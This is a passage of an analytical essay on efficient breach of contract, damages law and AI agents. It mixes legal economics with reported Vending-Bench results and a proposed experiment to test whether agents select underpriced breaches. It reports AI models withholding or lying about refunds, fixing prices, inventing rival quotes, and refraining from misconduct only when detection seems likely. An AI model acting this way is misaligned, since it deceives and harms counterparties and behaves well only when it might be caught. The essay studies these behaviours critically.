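Even the refunds don't show value-destroying breach. A business that withholds a $3.50 refund gains what the customer loses, apart from her annoyance and the time she spends complaining. Snacks and soft drinks have close substitutes, so a vending business offers few chances for a breach as wasteful as cancelling the wedding. The refund cases do suggest that some models won't compensate a customer for a loss if paying would reduce their score.

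It is uncertain how far this would carry over to real customers, because the models often know they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If the customers are simulated, nobody suffers a real loss, and L is zero. The model might behave differently towards a couple it believed to be real, or it might wrongly assume that a real couple was simulated and use the same excuse.

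Agents in real shops have had other problems. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a Claude agent that ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office. It lost money at first, and staff talked it into steep discounts that Holmes's bad man would be unlikely to give. Andon Labs has since given an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and a San Francisco shop with two human employees. A supplier whom Luna failed to pay could presumably sue the company, so the shop may eventually provide evidence that a simulation can't.

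### Restraint that depends on being caught

Not every model misbehaved, but the reasons models gave for behaving well also matter. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026), Andon Labs found none of the lies about refunds that it had reported for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often. Andon Labs thought that when the model refused an unethical action, it seemed to do so out of fear of bad consequences. Before one agreement to raise prices, the model considered in its reasoning whether this was something it would "get reported for", then noted that the simulation's rules didn't appear to forbid it. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had rejected collusion, writing that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

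Sonnet 4.5's stated reason is like a large n, because it would still apply if nobody could impose a penalty. Opus 4.8's stated reason is closer to an estimate of D. An agent restrained only by expected penalties has little reason to keep its word when D is close to zero, which is when the promisee most needs some other protection.

Fable 5's behaviour raises the same worry. It lied in negotiations and organized price-fixing, but refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the conduct rather than how much harm it would do. A model's written reasoning may also not fully explain why it acts. A better test would hold the harm fixed and change only the chance of detection.

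Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7, but this doesn't show that honesty lowers earnings. Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, accepted prices roughly twice as high, and often left its machine mostly empty.

Opus 4.1's reluctance to recommend breach can't be compared directly with Opus 4.6's unpaid refunds, because they are different models and Opus 4.1 was giving advice about a contract while Opus 4.6 was trying to maximize a score. To find out whether a model follows its own advice about breach, someone would have to give it the same contract twice, first as an adviser and then with the power to cancel.

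### Software that pays to leave a contract

Computer scientists were designing agents that could break contracts on purpose long before language models. In the 1990s Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed levelled commitment contracts, which either party may leave by paying a penalty fixed in the contract. An agent that had agreed to one task could then switch to a much better one. Letia and Groza (2013) note in *Automating the Dispute Resolution in a Task Dependency Network* that game theory shows such contracts can make trade more efficient.

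Sandholm and Lesser also found that when both parties may want to leave a contract, each has a reason to wait, because the one who leaves first pays the penalty and the other collects it. Suppose a seller could gain 60 by leaving, and the penalty and the buyer's loss are both 40. The seller keeps 20 if he leaves now. If he waits, there is a 30% chance that the buyer will leave first, which would give the seller his 60 plus the penalty of 40. Otherwise he misses his opportunity and performs. Waiting is worth 30 on average, so he waits, and 70% of the time a breach that would have created 20 of value doesn't happen.

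On these figures, the photographer would leave at once only for a gain above about 74, although breach is efficient at anything above 40, so strategic behaviour here produces too few breaches. Sandholm and Lesser showed that levelled commitment can still leave both sides better off than a contract neither can leave. The incentive to wait would matter in a market where agents on both sides keep looking for better deals. It wouldn't help the couple, because their photographer has no reason to expect them to call off the wedding.

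Letia and Groza then worked out what software agents would owe each other under several rules from contract law. In one example, a buyer has agreed to pay 12 for a good it values at 15, so a supplier who breaches owes 3 in expectation damages. The simulated market can get this right because every agent in its auction does best by bidding its true value. A court has no such bid from the couple. If the buyer can find a substitute, Letia and Groza assume it is identical and award only the difference in price, which would leave the couple with their $500.

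The model also has a rule similar to the one in *Hadley*. It caps damages based on the promisee's spending at the contract price unless she gave notice of the risk. For the baker's gear, the cap would be $400.

Letia and Groza want agents to know the penalty rules in advance, because otherwise an agent can't reason about when to keep its commitments. Knowing the rules helps when penalties are close to losses, but it makes a selection effect possible when they aren't.

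*Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (Groza, 2013) presents DEMCA, a simulator that comes closer to the experiment needed to test the selection effect. In each round, an agent can bid, breach or do nothing, and the program calculates what it owes under one of five rules: expectation damages, reliance damages, lost opportunity, a fixed penalty or a percentage of the contract price. But a programmer writes each agent's strategy, such as how often it breaches or whether it shares information. The simulator can therefore compare the effects of strategies, but it can't show whether an agent that developed its own strategy would choose the underpriced breaches.

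Loyal Agents' *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (2026) is a more recent framework for checking whether an agent honours a different kind of obligation, namely contractual duties such as loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure. Its survey of consumer terms for leading models found none that expressly accepted a duty of loyalty. Such a duty is ordinarily owed to the person the agent acts for, so the photographer's agent could cancel the wedding booking, disclose its reasons to him in full and still be loyal to him.

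### How to test for the selection effect

The first step would be to separate damages from losses, which Rizner and Krzus's cases keep equal. Suppose an agent can gain $1,000 by breaking any of four contracts. Damages and the real loss are each either $600 or $1,400, and the agent has enough information to estimate both. What it breaks reveals what it is comparing:

| Agent's rule | Damages $600, loss $600 | Damages $600, loss $1,400 | Damages $1,400, loss $600 | Damages $1,400, loss $1,400 |
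|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare gain with damages | Breach | Breach | Perform | Perform |
| Compare gain with loss | Breach | Perform | Breach | Perform |
| Breach only if gain exceeds both | Breach | Perform | Perform | Perform |
| Keep every promise | Perform | Perform | Perform | Perform |

When damages of $600 match the loss, a breach doesn't show whether the agent considered the other party's loss or only the damages it would owe. The most informative contract has damages of $600 and a loss of $1,400, because only an agent that ignores the uncompensated $800 will breach it.

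The second step would test whether agents find such contracts by themselves. Researchers could give each agent 400 customer files based on the earlier model, in which every breach costs the promisee 100 and a simulated court awards either 60 or 140. For half the agents, the files would contain clues that predict the award under ordinary legal rules, such as a new business with no sales records. For the other half, the awards would be random.

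The test would need to measure the share of broken contracts that are underpriced, as well as the number of breaches. The earlier model predicts that a selfish agent will break about 200 of the 400 contracts in either condition. But if the agent can predict the awards, about 70% of the contracts it breaks should be underpriced, instead of 50%. If the true share were 50%, chance would rarely push the observed share among 200 broken contracts above 57%. The files would have to differ enough to count as separate tests, since 400 copies of one story would mostly measure the agent's response to that story.

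The researchers could also charge the agent for legal research in the simulation. The earlier model predicts that a selfish agent will buy a forecast of the award only when its gain from breach is close to the average award, and will buy more forecasts as they get cheaper. An agent that followed this pattern and then broke the contracts that were cheap to break would be selecting on damages, whatever reasons it gave. In another version, the agent could choose its customers and draft its own terms. Researchers could then see whether it looked for people who were unlikely to sue or added clauses that made suing harder.

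The promisees should be real people who lose real money when the agent breaches, as in Wilkinson-Ryan's game, and the agent should know this. That removes the excuse that nobody gets hurt. The instructions should range from maximizing income net of damages to simply managing the bookings, because a breach under the first might only show that the agent does as it is told. Each model should also give advice on the same files in a separate session.

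Finally, a group of people should work through the files, and half of the group should get the agent's forecasts of what a court would award. If the people with forecasts broke the same contracts as the agent, easy access to forecasts would be enough to explain the selection effect. If they kept promises that the agent broke, the effect would be partly due to the agent's weaker reluctance to break its word.

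## What could keep underpriced breaches from destroying value?

In the tests proposed above, promisees can only wait for the agent's decision, but outside a test they can respond. The couple could pay the photographer to keep his word, or book him only at a price that allows for the risk of losing him. If AI tools made suing cheap enough, the couple could claim their $500. Some awards also exceed the loss, which might make up for the ones that fall short. If all this worked well, an agent could keep comparing g with D and destroy very little value.

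### Paying the photographer to keep his word

If the photographer cancels to take the $4,200 offer, he gains $700 after damages and the couple end up $1,500 worse off. Both sides do better if the couple instead pay him something between those two sums to keep the booking. If they split the difference, the couple pay him $1,100, he photographs the wedding, and they avoid the $800 net loss that a breach would have caused.

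Markovits and Schwartz call the simple theory of efficient breach vacuous because parties can strike bargains like this one. Their objection draws on the Coase theorem, the idea that the choice of remedy is unimportant when bargaining costs little. They also point out that the argument assumes renegotiating costs nothing and neither party has invested in the contract.

Even when bargaining prevents the breach, it transfers money from the couple to the photographer. They pay $4,100 for a $3,000 booking, which leaves him $1,100 better off than if no rival client had appeared. He gains more by using the rival's offer as a threat than he would by accepting it. The threat works only because damages are too low. If he owed the full $2,000, taking the $4,200 would leave him $800 worse off than keeping the original booking, and the couple could ignore the threat.

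An agent that maximized his income would therefore look for offers it had no intention of accepting, and it might invent them. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 both invented rival quotes in the vending simulation, and the couple would have trouble checking whether another client existed. American courts can undo a payment that someone extracted by threatening in bad faith to break a contract, but the couple would have to sue to get their $1,100 back.

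### Hold-up

The threat also affects what people do before anyone makes it. Markovits and Schwartz distinguish general investments, such as a factory whose widgets many buyers want, from relation-specific ones, such as a customized widget that only one buyer can use. Someone who has made a relation-specific investment has more to lose if the deal collapses, so the other side can demand more to go through with it, a problem economists call hold-up.

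Suppose the couple can rent an old greenhouse for their photographs for $800. The setting suits their photographer's style and would make his pictures worth $1,000 more to them, but it would add nothing to a substitute's pictures, and a court would ignore the extra value. Renting it creates $200 of value. But if he then threatens to cancel, the couple stand to lose $2,500 instead of $1,500, and the midpoint of the bargaining range rises from $1,100 to $1,600. He collects half of the extra $1,000, so the couple have spent $800 for a benefit of only $500.

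Renting the greenhouse is worthwhile for the couple only if the chance of a threat is below 40%. In the earlier example of an agent that looks for rival clients, asking one client produced a tempting offer 10% of the time, and asking 20 produced one 88% of the time. The couple would rent the greenhouse if they expected the agent to ask one client, but not if they expected it to ask 20. The more active agent costs the couple and the photographer $200 of value without cancelling any weddings, so a researcher who counted only broken contracts would miss the loss.

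### When bargaining fails

Markovits and Schwartz defend money damages partly because a promisor who must pay the promisee's whole gain can decide whether to perform without renegotiating. Damages that are too low remove this advantage, because the promisee then has to bargain to protect herself.

She may fail because the agent doesn't know how much she values performance. Suppose it thinks half of its couples would bear a shortfall of $1,500 and the other half $1,000, and it makes each couple a single demand. If it asks for $1,000, every couple pays. If it asks for $1,500, half of them pay, and it breaches the other contracts for a profit of $700 each, so it earns an average of $1,100 per contract. It therefore asks for $1,500, and each breach destroys $300.

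An agent that could judge each couple's attachment from their messages would avoid this waste by charging each couple the most they would pay. Once a promisor can bargain, he benefits from estimating L, the real loss, and better estimates lead to fewer breaches but larger payments from the promisees.

There may also be too little time to negotiate. If the rival client wants an answer within the hour and the couple are on a plane, the agent has to weigh a certain $700 against a payment it may never get to negotiate.

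Bargaining is hardest when a breach affects many people. Suppose the printing firm with 2,000 album orders could earn $60,000 by cancelling them all and printing another job instead, and a class-action waiver means it would owe almost nothing. Its customers would lose $100,000 in total, so they could save their albums by paying the firm $40 each. But a customer who pays nothing still gets her album if enough of the others pay, so she has a reason to leave it to them, and if most customers do the same, the firm cancels the orders.

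Software agents on both sides could make negotiation fast and cheap, which would help when deadlines are close or sums are small. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites experiments in which language models bargained much as economic theory predicts. An earlier version of the chapter also mentions a study that found "large disparities" between AI agents in the deals they obtained. A business with a strong agent might get a couple with a weak one to pay close to $1,500 for performance.

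Bargaining can fail even when it takes little time or effort. Hadfield and Koh note that people often gain by delegating to a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are, and an AI agent's preferences are easier to choose than an employee's. Suppose the photographer tells his agent to refuse anything below $1,300, and the couple tell theirs to pay no more than $900. Either instruction would get a better price from an ordinary negotiator, but together they rule out a deal and lead to a breach that destroys $800. Hadfield and Koh raise this possible "race to the bottom" as a question for research and have no evidence yet of how common it would be.

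### Paying less for an unreliable promise

Couples could also protect themselves by paying less to book a photographer who might cancel. Suppose an opportunistic agent, one that breaches whenever that is profitable, cancels 40% of a photographer's bookings. As in the wedding example, the photographer keeps $700 from each cancellation and the couple bear a $1,500 shortfall. Ignoring renegotiation, such a booking costs a couple $600 on average and earns the photographer an extra $280.

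If couples can recognize this kind of agent, they will pay $3,000 for a reliable photographer and $2,400 for an opportunistic one. The opportunistic photographer gains $280 from his breaches but loses $600 on the price, so he would be $320 better off with a reliable agent. That $320 is the value his breaches destroy (40% of $800).

If couples can't tell the two apart, they pay every photographer the same:

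| Average income per booking | Reliable agent | Opportunistic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Couples can tell them apart | $3,000 | $2,680 |
| Couples can't tell, half of each kind | $2,700 | $2,980 |
| Couples can't tell, nearly all opportunistic | $2,400 | $2,680 |

In the bottom two rows, an opportunistic agent earns $280 more than a reliable one. Photographers therefore switch to opportunistic agents, and the price falls towards $2,400. In the end, each photographer earns $320 less than if they had all kept reliable agents, but none of them can gain by switching back alone.

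Even this fall in price will happen only if couples expect trouble. Most people Wilkinson-Ryan and colleagues surveyed thought a judge would, or should, order a seller to perform. If couples believe this, they will keep paying $3,000, and an opportunistic agent will earn $3,280.

A reliable photographer could set himself apart by promising to pay $2,000 if he cancelled, provided a court would enforce the promise. It would cost him nothing as long as he never cancelled, and it would remove his agent's reason to cancel for $4,200. But a couple would see why his promise was worth more than a competitor's only if they knew that ordinary damages are low.

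Reviews and other records of past conduct also help people tell reliable parties from unreliable ones. Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents lack the systems of identity and registration that let people and companies build such records. Agents might also erase or falsify their records. Even a good record may be weak evidence of future conduct, because a photographer with five years of happy customers can change his agent's model or instructions overnight, and Rizner and Krzus found that both affect how often an agent recommends breach.

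Agents might be able to establish trust in a way that people can't. Hadfield and Koh describe theoretical work in which programs read each other's source code before they deal, which can make cooperation possible even in a single encounter. A couple's agent could then refuse to book with any program that compares g with D. This would be much harder with today's agents because, as Hadfield and Koh acknowledge, the workings of large neural networks are still largely mysterious.

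### Awards that exceed the loss

Courts sometimes award more than the promisee lost, usually because they apply a market price that didn't affect her. Scott's *The Case for Market Damages* discusses *Nobs Chemical v. Koppers*, a 1980 federal appeals case. Nobs agreed to sell Koppers 1,000 tons of cumene, a hydrocarbon, for $540,000. Nobs arranged to buy the cumene in Brazil and ship it for $445,000, which would have left a profit of $95,000. The market price then fell to about $220 a ton, and Koppers backed out. Nobs persuaded its supplier to release it and sued Koppers for about $320,000, the difference between the contract price and the market price. The court awarded only the $95,000 in lost profit.

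The US Supreme Court had done the opposite in *United States v. Burton Coal* (1927). The government had agreed to pay $6.75 a ton for coal that the seller had arranged to get for about $6.30. After the market price dropped to $2.15, the government refused delivery. The seller received $4.60 for every ton, although it would have made only 45 cents by delivering.

Scott points out that awards like this exceed the loss only if the promisee can get out of her own contract with a third party. If Nobs had been unable to get out of its Brazilian order, it would have had to pay far more for the cumene than the cumene was worth, and $320,000 would have roughly matched its loss.

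He also denies that the larger sum is too much. Anyone who just wants a supply of cumene can agree to pay whatever the market price turns out to be. In his view, people fix a price to exchange the risk that the market will move, and Nobs would have received nothing extra if the market had risen. The market measure protects the contract's value as a kind of option, whatever use the seller later made of it. Capping damages at lost profits lets the buyer take over the seller's bargain with its supplier for nothing, which encourages buyers to breach when prices fall.

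On these figures, Koppers could save about $320,000 by buying elsewhere, pay $95,000 and keep $225,000. The breach looks efficient if we count only Koppers and Nobs, but it may have created no value, because much of the $225,000 probably came from the Brazilian supplier, which had lost a sale at the old price.

Market damages would have done little harm here even if they exceeded Nobs's loss. A buyer who no longer needs the cumene can take delivery and resell it at a loss of $320 a ton, the same amount he would pay in damages. Apart from the cost of shipping and reselling, he has no reason to prefer breaching or taking delivery, so high damages don't leave the goods with someone who can't use them.

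Such awards also don't help promisees whose damages are too low. If the court had awarded Nobs $320,000, the excess of $225,000 would have offset the shortfalls of 150 couples in a national average, but no photographer would have had any more reason to keep his word. Because of the selection effect, generous awards raise average damages across all contracts more than they raise damages in the contracts that promisors break.

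The generous awards were also becoming rarer when Scott wrote in 1990. He found that most courts then capped market damages at the promisee's lost profit, though one federal appeals court had held in 1985 that a higher market measure wasn't reason enough to impose the cap. The cap can leave the promisee with less than it lost. Because Nobs cancelled part of its Brazilian order, it lost a volume discount and paid $25 a ton more for the cumene it still needed. Koppers successfully argued that this was a consequential loss it didn't have to cover, and Nobs also had to pay its own legal fees.

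Sellers can respond by charging more, as the couples did by paying less, but Scott expects some waste to remain. The cap applies only to sellers who have arranged their supplies in advance, so it gives sellers a reason to buy at the last minute, even when ordering early would be cheaper.

### Do AI tools make claims cheaper?

AI tools seem to be helping more people file lawsuits, but there is little sign yet that they help people win. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer was about 11% for two decades, then 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs, who filed about 19,700 cases a year without a lawyer before 2023 and about 39,200 in 2025. Cases with lawyers did not decline.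 Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on samples of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged one of 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026.

MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts as saying the figures don't prove AI caused the increase. Rising debt could also bring people to court, and filings by people without lawyers grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. The recent growth is several times larger, so debt is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

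In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose by 5.61 percentage points overall after the release of ChatGPT, but only 3.28 points in contract cases. Federal courts also hear few disputes like the couple's, because a case between citizens of different states that involves no federal law must be worth more than $75,000. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state courts, which handle over 90% of cases, but they haven't measured it.

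Filing a claim doesn't ensure compensation. Shah and Levy found that clear wins stayed below 1% among cases without lawyers that ended within 180 days. Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, but that count doesn't show how much anyone received. Cohen-Sasson studied civil rights cases and a mixed group of claims under other statutes, and found that complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more law but were dismissed more often (61.1% versus 53.6%). AI may not be the cause, since people with weaker cases may rely on it more. Still, these findings don't show that AI helps promisees prove their losses. The baker could use it to organize her accounts, but she would still have no sales records for pastries she never sold.

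Even a weak claim can deter a breach, because the promisor has to pay to defend against it. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, describes AI-using plaintiffs as costly new opponents for large law firms. One firm counted 49% more employment lawsuits filed without lawyers in 2025 than the year before.

AI could deter breach by making it cheaper to sue, but the effect is weaker if defending a claim becomes cheaper too. Suppose AI cuts the couple's cost of suing from $2,000 to $300. They have a 90% chance of winning $500, so they now sue. If the photographer would spend $2,000 on his defence, his expected cost of breach rises from about zero to $2,450, well above his $1,200 gain. Even if they settle halfway between the $150 the couple could expect to net from a trial and the $2,450 it would cost him, he pays $1,300, so he keeps the booking. But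 if an AI tool cuts his defence costs to $200, his expected cost is at most $650, and he cancels.

Federal lawsuits are already producing more paperwork. Shah and Levy counted docket entries in the first 180 days of each case and found that, by mid-2025, entries per case had risen by 38% in cases without lawyers and 23% in cases with them. Because there were also more cases, each court's total docket entries from cases without lawyers were 158% higher than before. Cases were still closing about as quickly as before the pandemic. But only Congress can add federal judgeships, and if a backlog builds up, the delay will make breach cheaper.

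Even a free and instant claim would help the couple little, because it would raise the price of breach to only $500, and the agent would still cancel for $4,200. The baker could gain much more if she had told her supplier about the airline order. If AI cut the cost of a trial from $45,000 to $10,000, her $23,200 claim would be worth pursuing even with a 50% chance of winning, and the supplier would expect to lose more than the $8,000 he gained by selling her gear to someone else.

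## How can the law correct a price of breach that is too low?

Even if suing were cheaper, the couple would still claim only $500 for a loss of $2,000, so the remedy must also change. Some remedies require less information about the loss than expectation damages do, and others leave the valuation to someone who knows more than the court.

### Prices and sanctions

Expectation damages work like a price, since a promisor may breach as often as he likes if he pays for the loss each time. According to the digest of Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) in the Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty*, a price is money that officials charge for something the law permits, and a sanction is a penalty for something it forbids. A price usually varies with the harm an act causes and ignores the actor's state of mind, while a sanction usually varies with the state of mind and need not vary with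 the harm.

A sanction also makes the cost of an act jump when it crosses from permitted to forbidden. Most people stay on the permitted side, so a moderate error in the size of the sanction changes little. Suppose cancelling a wedding without the couple's consent cost the photographer $10,000. His agent would turn down any offer below $13,000. If a court mistakenly set the sanction at $8,000, the agent would turn down any offer below $11,000, and hardly anyone offers that much for a Saturday. With ordinary damages, an error of $1,500 changes the agent's answer to every offer between $3,500 and $5,000.

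Cooter therefore recommended prices where officials can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity is desirable. He recommended sanctions where they know what people should do but can't measure the harm. Coal fits the first description, because a court can look up its price but doesn't know how often a mine should break its contracts. Weddings are closer to the second, because a court can't tell what the pictures are worth to the couple but can be fairly confident that a photographer should seldom drop a wedding for another client. The $10,000 sanction would still block some good cancellations, since any offer above $5,000 is worth more than the couple's loss.

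Migotti (2024) argues in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost* that penalties and prices are not equivalent in practice, even though both attach costs to actions. That may be right for people who care whether they are breaking a rule. But an agent that only maximized income would treat a sanction as a very high price, so the sanction would have to be large enough to make breach unprofitable.

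### Ordering the promisor to perform

With specific performance, the court doesn't have to value the loss. If the promisee can insist on performance, the promisor has to pay her to release him, and she will refuse anything below her real loss. Suppose the Peevyhouses could have forced the coal company to restore their farm, and restoration was worth $10,000 to them. The company would have saved $29,000 by leaving the land as it was, so it would have paid the family between $10,000 and $29,000 instead of $300. The land would have stayed unrestored, which was efficient on these figures, and the court would not have needed to know how much the family valued restoration.

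An order to perform therefore protects personal value, and it also protects against losses that the promisee couldn't prove or the promisor couldn't foresee. American courts grant it mainly for land and unique goods. Markovits and Schwartz note that the Uniform Commercial Code has made such an order easier to get, but that getting one can take too long and is impossible once the promisor has sold the property to an innocent buyer. An order that required a hearing would come too late for the baker, who needs her gear this week.

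Courts also won't force anyone to take photographs, because they don't order people to perform personal services. But they sometimes forbid the promisor to work for a competitor. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), an English court stopped an opera singer from appearing at a second theatre after she had promised to sing only at the first. A similar order would prevent the photographer from taking the rival booking, so he would gain nothing by cancelling. But the couple would have to find out in time, hire a lawyer and persuade a judge that his services were special enough.

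The power to insist on performance can also give the promisee too much leverage. In *Ruxley*, an order to rebuild the pool would have let Mr Forsyth demand almost £21,560 to accept the shallower pool, although a judge had valued the missing depth at £2,500. If he and the builders couldn't agree on a sum, the builders would have had to demolish a sound pool.

Economists disagree about how much this bargaining costs. Standen's *The Fallacy of Full Compensation* (1995) cites Edward Yorio's argument that buyers can usually find a substitute more cheaply than sellers can, so making the buyer find one saves money. Alan Schwartz, who later defended money damages with Markovits, argued in 1979 that negotiating after a breach costs no more under specific performance than under damages. The answer probably depends on the contract. Two companies with lawyers can agree on a release in an afternoon, while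 2,000 customers of a printing firm would have trouble agreeing on one.

### A sum agreed in advance

A liquidated damages clause lets the promisee state her loss in advance, including personal value and profits that would be hard to prove. The couple and the photographer could set the sum at $2,000, the couple's real loss.

American courts enforce such a sum only if it is reasonable. Under section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, they compare it with the loss that the parties anticipated or that the breach actually caused, and consider how hard the loss is to prove. They treat an unreasonably large sum as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. A court that puts the couple's loss at $500 might well strike down a clause for $2,000. It would then be judging the clause by the same measure of loss that the couple had tried to avoid. Their best reply would be that courts allow more latitude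 when a loss is hard to prove, and the value of a photographer's style is very hard to prove.

English law has become more willing to enforce agreed sums. Since the UK Supreme Court decided *Cavendish v Makdessi* and *ParkingEye v Beavis* together in 2015, a sum is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to the promisee's legitimate interest in performance. The court upheld an £85 charge against a motorist who had overstayed in a free car park, although the operator had lost nothing directly. Under that test, a couple's interest in having their chosen photographer at their wedding should easily justify $2,000.

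The penalty doctrine does protect some people. Without it, a promisee who would receive more than she lost would have a reason to provoke a breach, and a business could enforce a heavy charge hidden in terms that its customers never read. The case for applying the doctrine to experienced companies is weaker. In *Lake River v. Carborundum* (1985), Richard Posner, by then a federal appeals judge, observed that agreeing to a penalty can make a promise more credible, but he struck the clause down because Illinois law required him to.

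Courts are much less strict about sums that are too small than about sums that are too large, and tend to treat the small ones as ordinary limits on liability. A photographer who caps his liability at $100 is therefore more likely to get his clause enforced than a couple who ask for $10,000 are to get theirs enforced. A business that writes the contract has more legal freedom to lower the price of breach than to raise it.

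The promisee must still collect the money. If the couple have a 90% chance of winning in court, a $2,000 clause is worth $1,800 to them, which is less than the $2,000 the lawyer charges in the earlier example. Unless they can use a small-claims court, they would do better to have the photographer deposit the money with a third party, who pays it to them if he cancels. The photographer would then have to sue if he thought the payment was wrong.

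### Multiplying the award

If promisors escape paying for many of their breaches, courts can make them pay more when they are caught. Let p be the chance that a promisor ends up paying for a breach. Leaving legal costs aside, he expects to pay the right amount if

award = L ÷ p

Jeremy Bentham noted a version of this rule for punishments in 1789. If a breach costs each promisee $1,000 and half of them collect, the award should be $2,000. Each successful claimant then receives twice her loss, but Craswell explains that economists judge an award by the incentives it creates, not by whether it counts as compensation.

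Unfortunately, p varies from person to person. Suppose half of a firm's customers would collect 80% of the time and the other half only 20% of the time. The average is 50%, so a court that knew only the average would double every award. Assume, as in the earlier model of selection, that the firm's gain from breach is equally likely to be anything between zero and twice the loss:

| | Expected cost of breach, frequent claimants | Expected cost of breach, rare claimants | Value created per contract if the firm can't tell them apart | Value created per contract if it can |
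|---|---|---|---|---|
| No multiplier | $800 | $200 | $188 | $165 |
| Every award doubled | $1,600 | $400 | $250 | $160 |
| Awards multiplied by 1.25 and 5 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $250 | $250 |

Doubling damages works perfectly if the firm can't tell its customers apart. If it can, doubling is slightly worse than having no multiplier. It raises the average price of breach to the right level but widens the difference in price between the two groups from $600 to $1,200. The firm would break 80% of its contracts with customers who rarely claim and only 20% of the others, though it ought to break more of those. The best single multiplier against such a firm is about 1.5, which creates $184 of value per contract. To do better, a court would have to estimate how likely each customer was to claim, the same forecast the firm's agent makes.

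A multiplier also changes the probability of collecting damages, which is what it is based on. If one couple in ten collects, dividing their $2,000 loss by 10% gives an award of $20,000. But every couple would hire a lawyer for that much, and the photographer, who has a 90% chance of losing each case, would then expect to pay $18,000 per breach.

American courts don't multiply damages for an ordinary breach of contract, but legislatures have allowed it for some kinds of misconduct towards consumers. In Massachusetts, for example, a business that knowingly treats a consumer unfairly or deceptively can owe two or three times her damages, plus her lawyer's fees. The fee award may matter more than the multiplier, because it helps most in the small cases where p is lowest.

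### Taking the gain

Disgorgement requires a court to measure the promisor's gain, which is sometimes much easier than measuring the promisee's loss. A court can see from the rival client's booking that the photographer gained $1,200 by cancelling, but it has no similar record of the enjoyment the couple lost.

Traditionally, American courts made a party give up the profit from a breach only in narrow classes of cases, such as the betrayal of a position of trust. Markovits and Schwartz cite *Snepp v. United States* (1980), in which a former CIA agent had to give up his earnings from a book he published without the review his contract required. Section 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment would extend the remedy to any deliberate, profitable breach where damages don't adequately protect the promisee.

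If a court applied section 39 to the photographer, the couple would receive $1,200 instead of $500, which is still $800 less than their loss. The promisor's gain from a value-destroying breach is always smaller than the promisee's loss, so disgorgement can remove the promisor's reason to breach but can't fully compensate the promisee.

It doesn't give him much reason to perform, either. Huang (2016), in *The Equipoise Effect*, points out that a person who expects to lose exactly his net gain will break even, which leaves him with no preference between breaching and performing. Suppose a court takes the whole gain with probability r and otherwise awards ordinary damages. The promisor then expects to make

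r × 0 + (1 − r) × (g − D)

This is positive whenever g is above D and negative whenever g is below D, however often the court orders disgorgement. If damages are accurate, mixing in some disgorgement does not change any decision about whether to breach. Huang sees this as useful because a court could order disgorgement when the harm is hard to measure and still give promisors the same incentives as accurate damages.

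By the same logic, the threat of disgorgement may not deter breach where damages are too low. The photographer would keep $700 after paying ordinary damages. If his agent expects a 90% chance of disgorgement, cancelling is still worth $70 to him on average, so the agent cancels. The threat works only if something else makes cancelling unprofitable, such as $200 in legal costs or a court that takes slightly more than the gain.

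Where damages do match the loss, disgorgement may prevent a useful sale. Dagan's *Restitutionary Damages for Breach of Contract* gives the example of a seller who has promised goods for $100,000 to a buyer who would make $5,000 from them. A third party who needs them desperately pays $125,000. The English Court of Appeal's approach in *Surrey County Council v. Bredero Homes* would give the buyer $5,000, though the House of Lords accepted disgorgement for some breaches of contract in a 2001 case. The Israeli Supreme Court's approach in *Adras* would give him the seller's extra $25,000. Under the Israeli rule, the seller gains nothing from the better sale unless she first persuades the buyer to share the proceeds.

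Dagan concludes that efficiency supports the English rule, while a duty of good faith between the parties could support dividing the profit. Dividing it would protect the couple poorly, since a photographer who keeps half of $700 still profits by cancelling.

### Nebraska's water

In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered Nebraska to disgorge part of its gain from breaching a water-sharing agreement with Kansas. The 1943 agreement allots 49% of the water in the Republican River basin to Nebraska, 40% to Kansas and 11% to Colorado. Nebraska is upstream of Kansas for much of the river's course, and in 2005 and 2006 it used about 17% more than its share. Kansas lost $3.7 million, which Nebraska agreed to pay.

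Water was worth much more on Nebraska's farmland than on Kansas's, so Nebraska's gain was probably several times as large as Kansas's loss. Nebraska could take the water, compensate Kansas for its loss and still profit, which the U.S. Supreme Court called "nearly a recipe for breach". The Court ordered Nebraska to pay $1.8 million of its gains on top of compensation for Kansas's loss. An order to deliver water might have served the same purpose, but both states agreed that such an order would raise difficult questions about when and where to deliver the water.

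This breach may have been efficient by the economic test, since the water went where it was worth more and the damages covered the measured loss. The case therefore isn't an example of a court correcting damages that were too low. The Court wanted Nebraska to keep to the agreement rather than treat Kansas's share as something it could buy without asking.

Nebraska objected that it had not broken the agreement deliberately. But it had planned to cut groundwater pumping by only 5%, with no evidence that this would be enough, and had left control to local boards made up mostly of farmers who benefited from pumping. The boards faced no penalty if they missed the target. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Nebraska had recklessly gambled with Kansas's rights. It also noted that, under the official comment to section 39, a breach is deliberate if the party acts despite a known risk of violating another's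 rights, but not if the breach results from negligence or a failed attempt to perform. By that reasoning, a firm that knew its software agent would probably break a promise might face disgorgement even if it never told the agent to do so.

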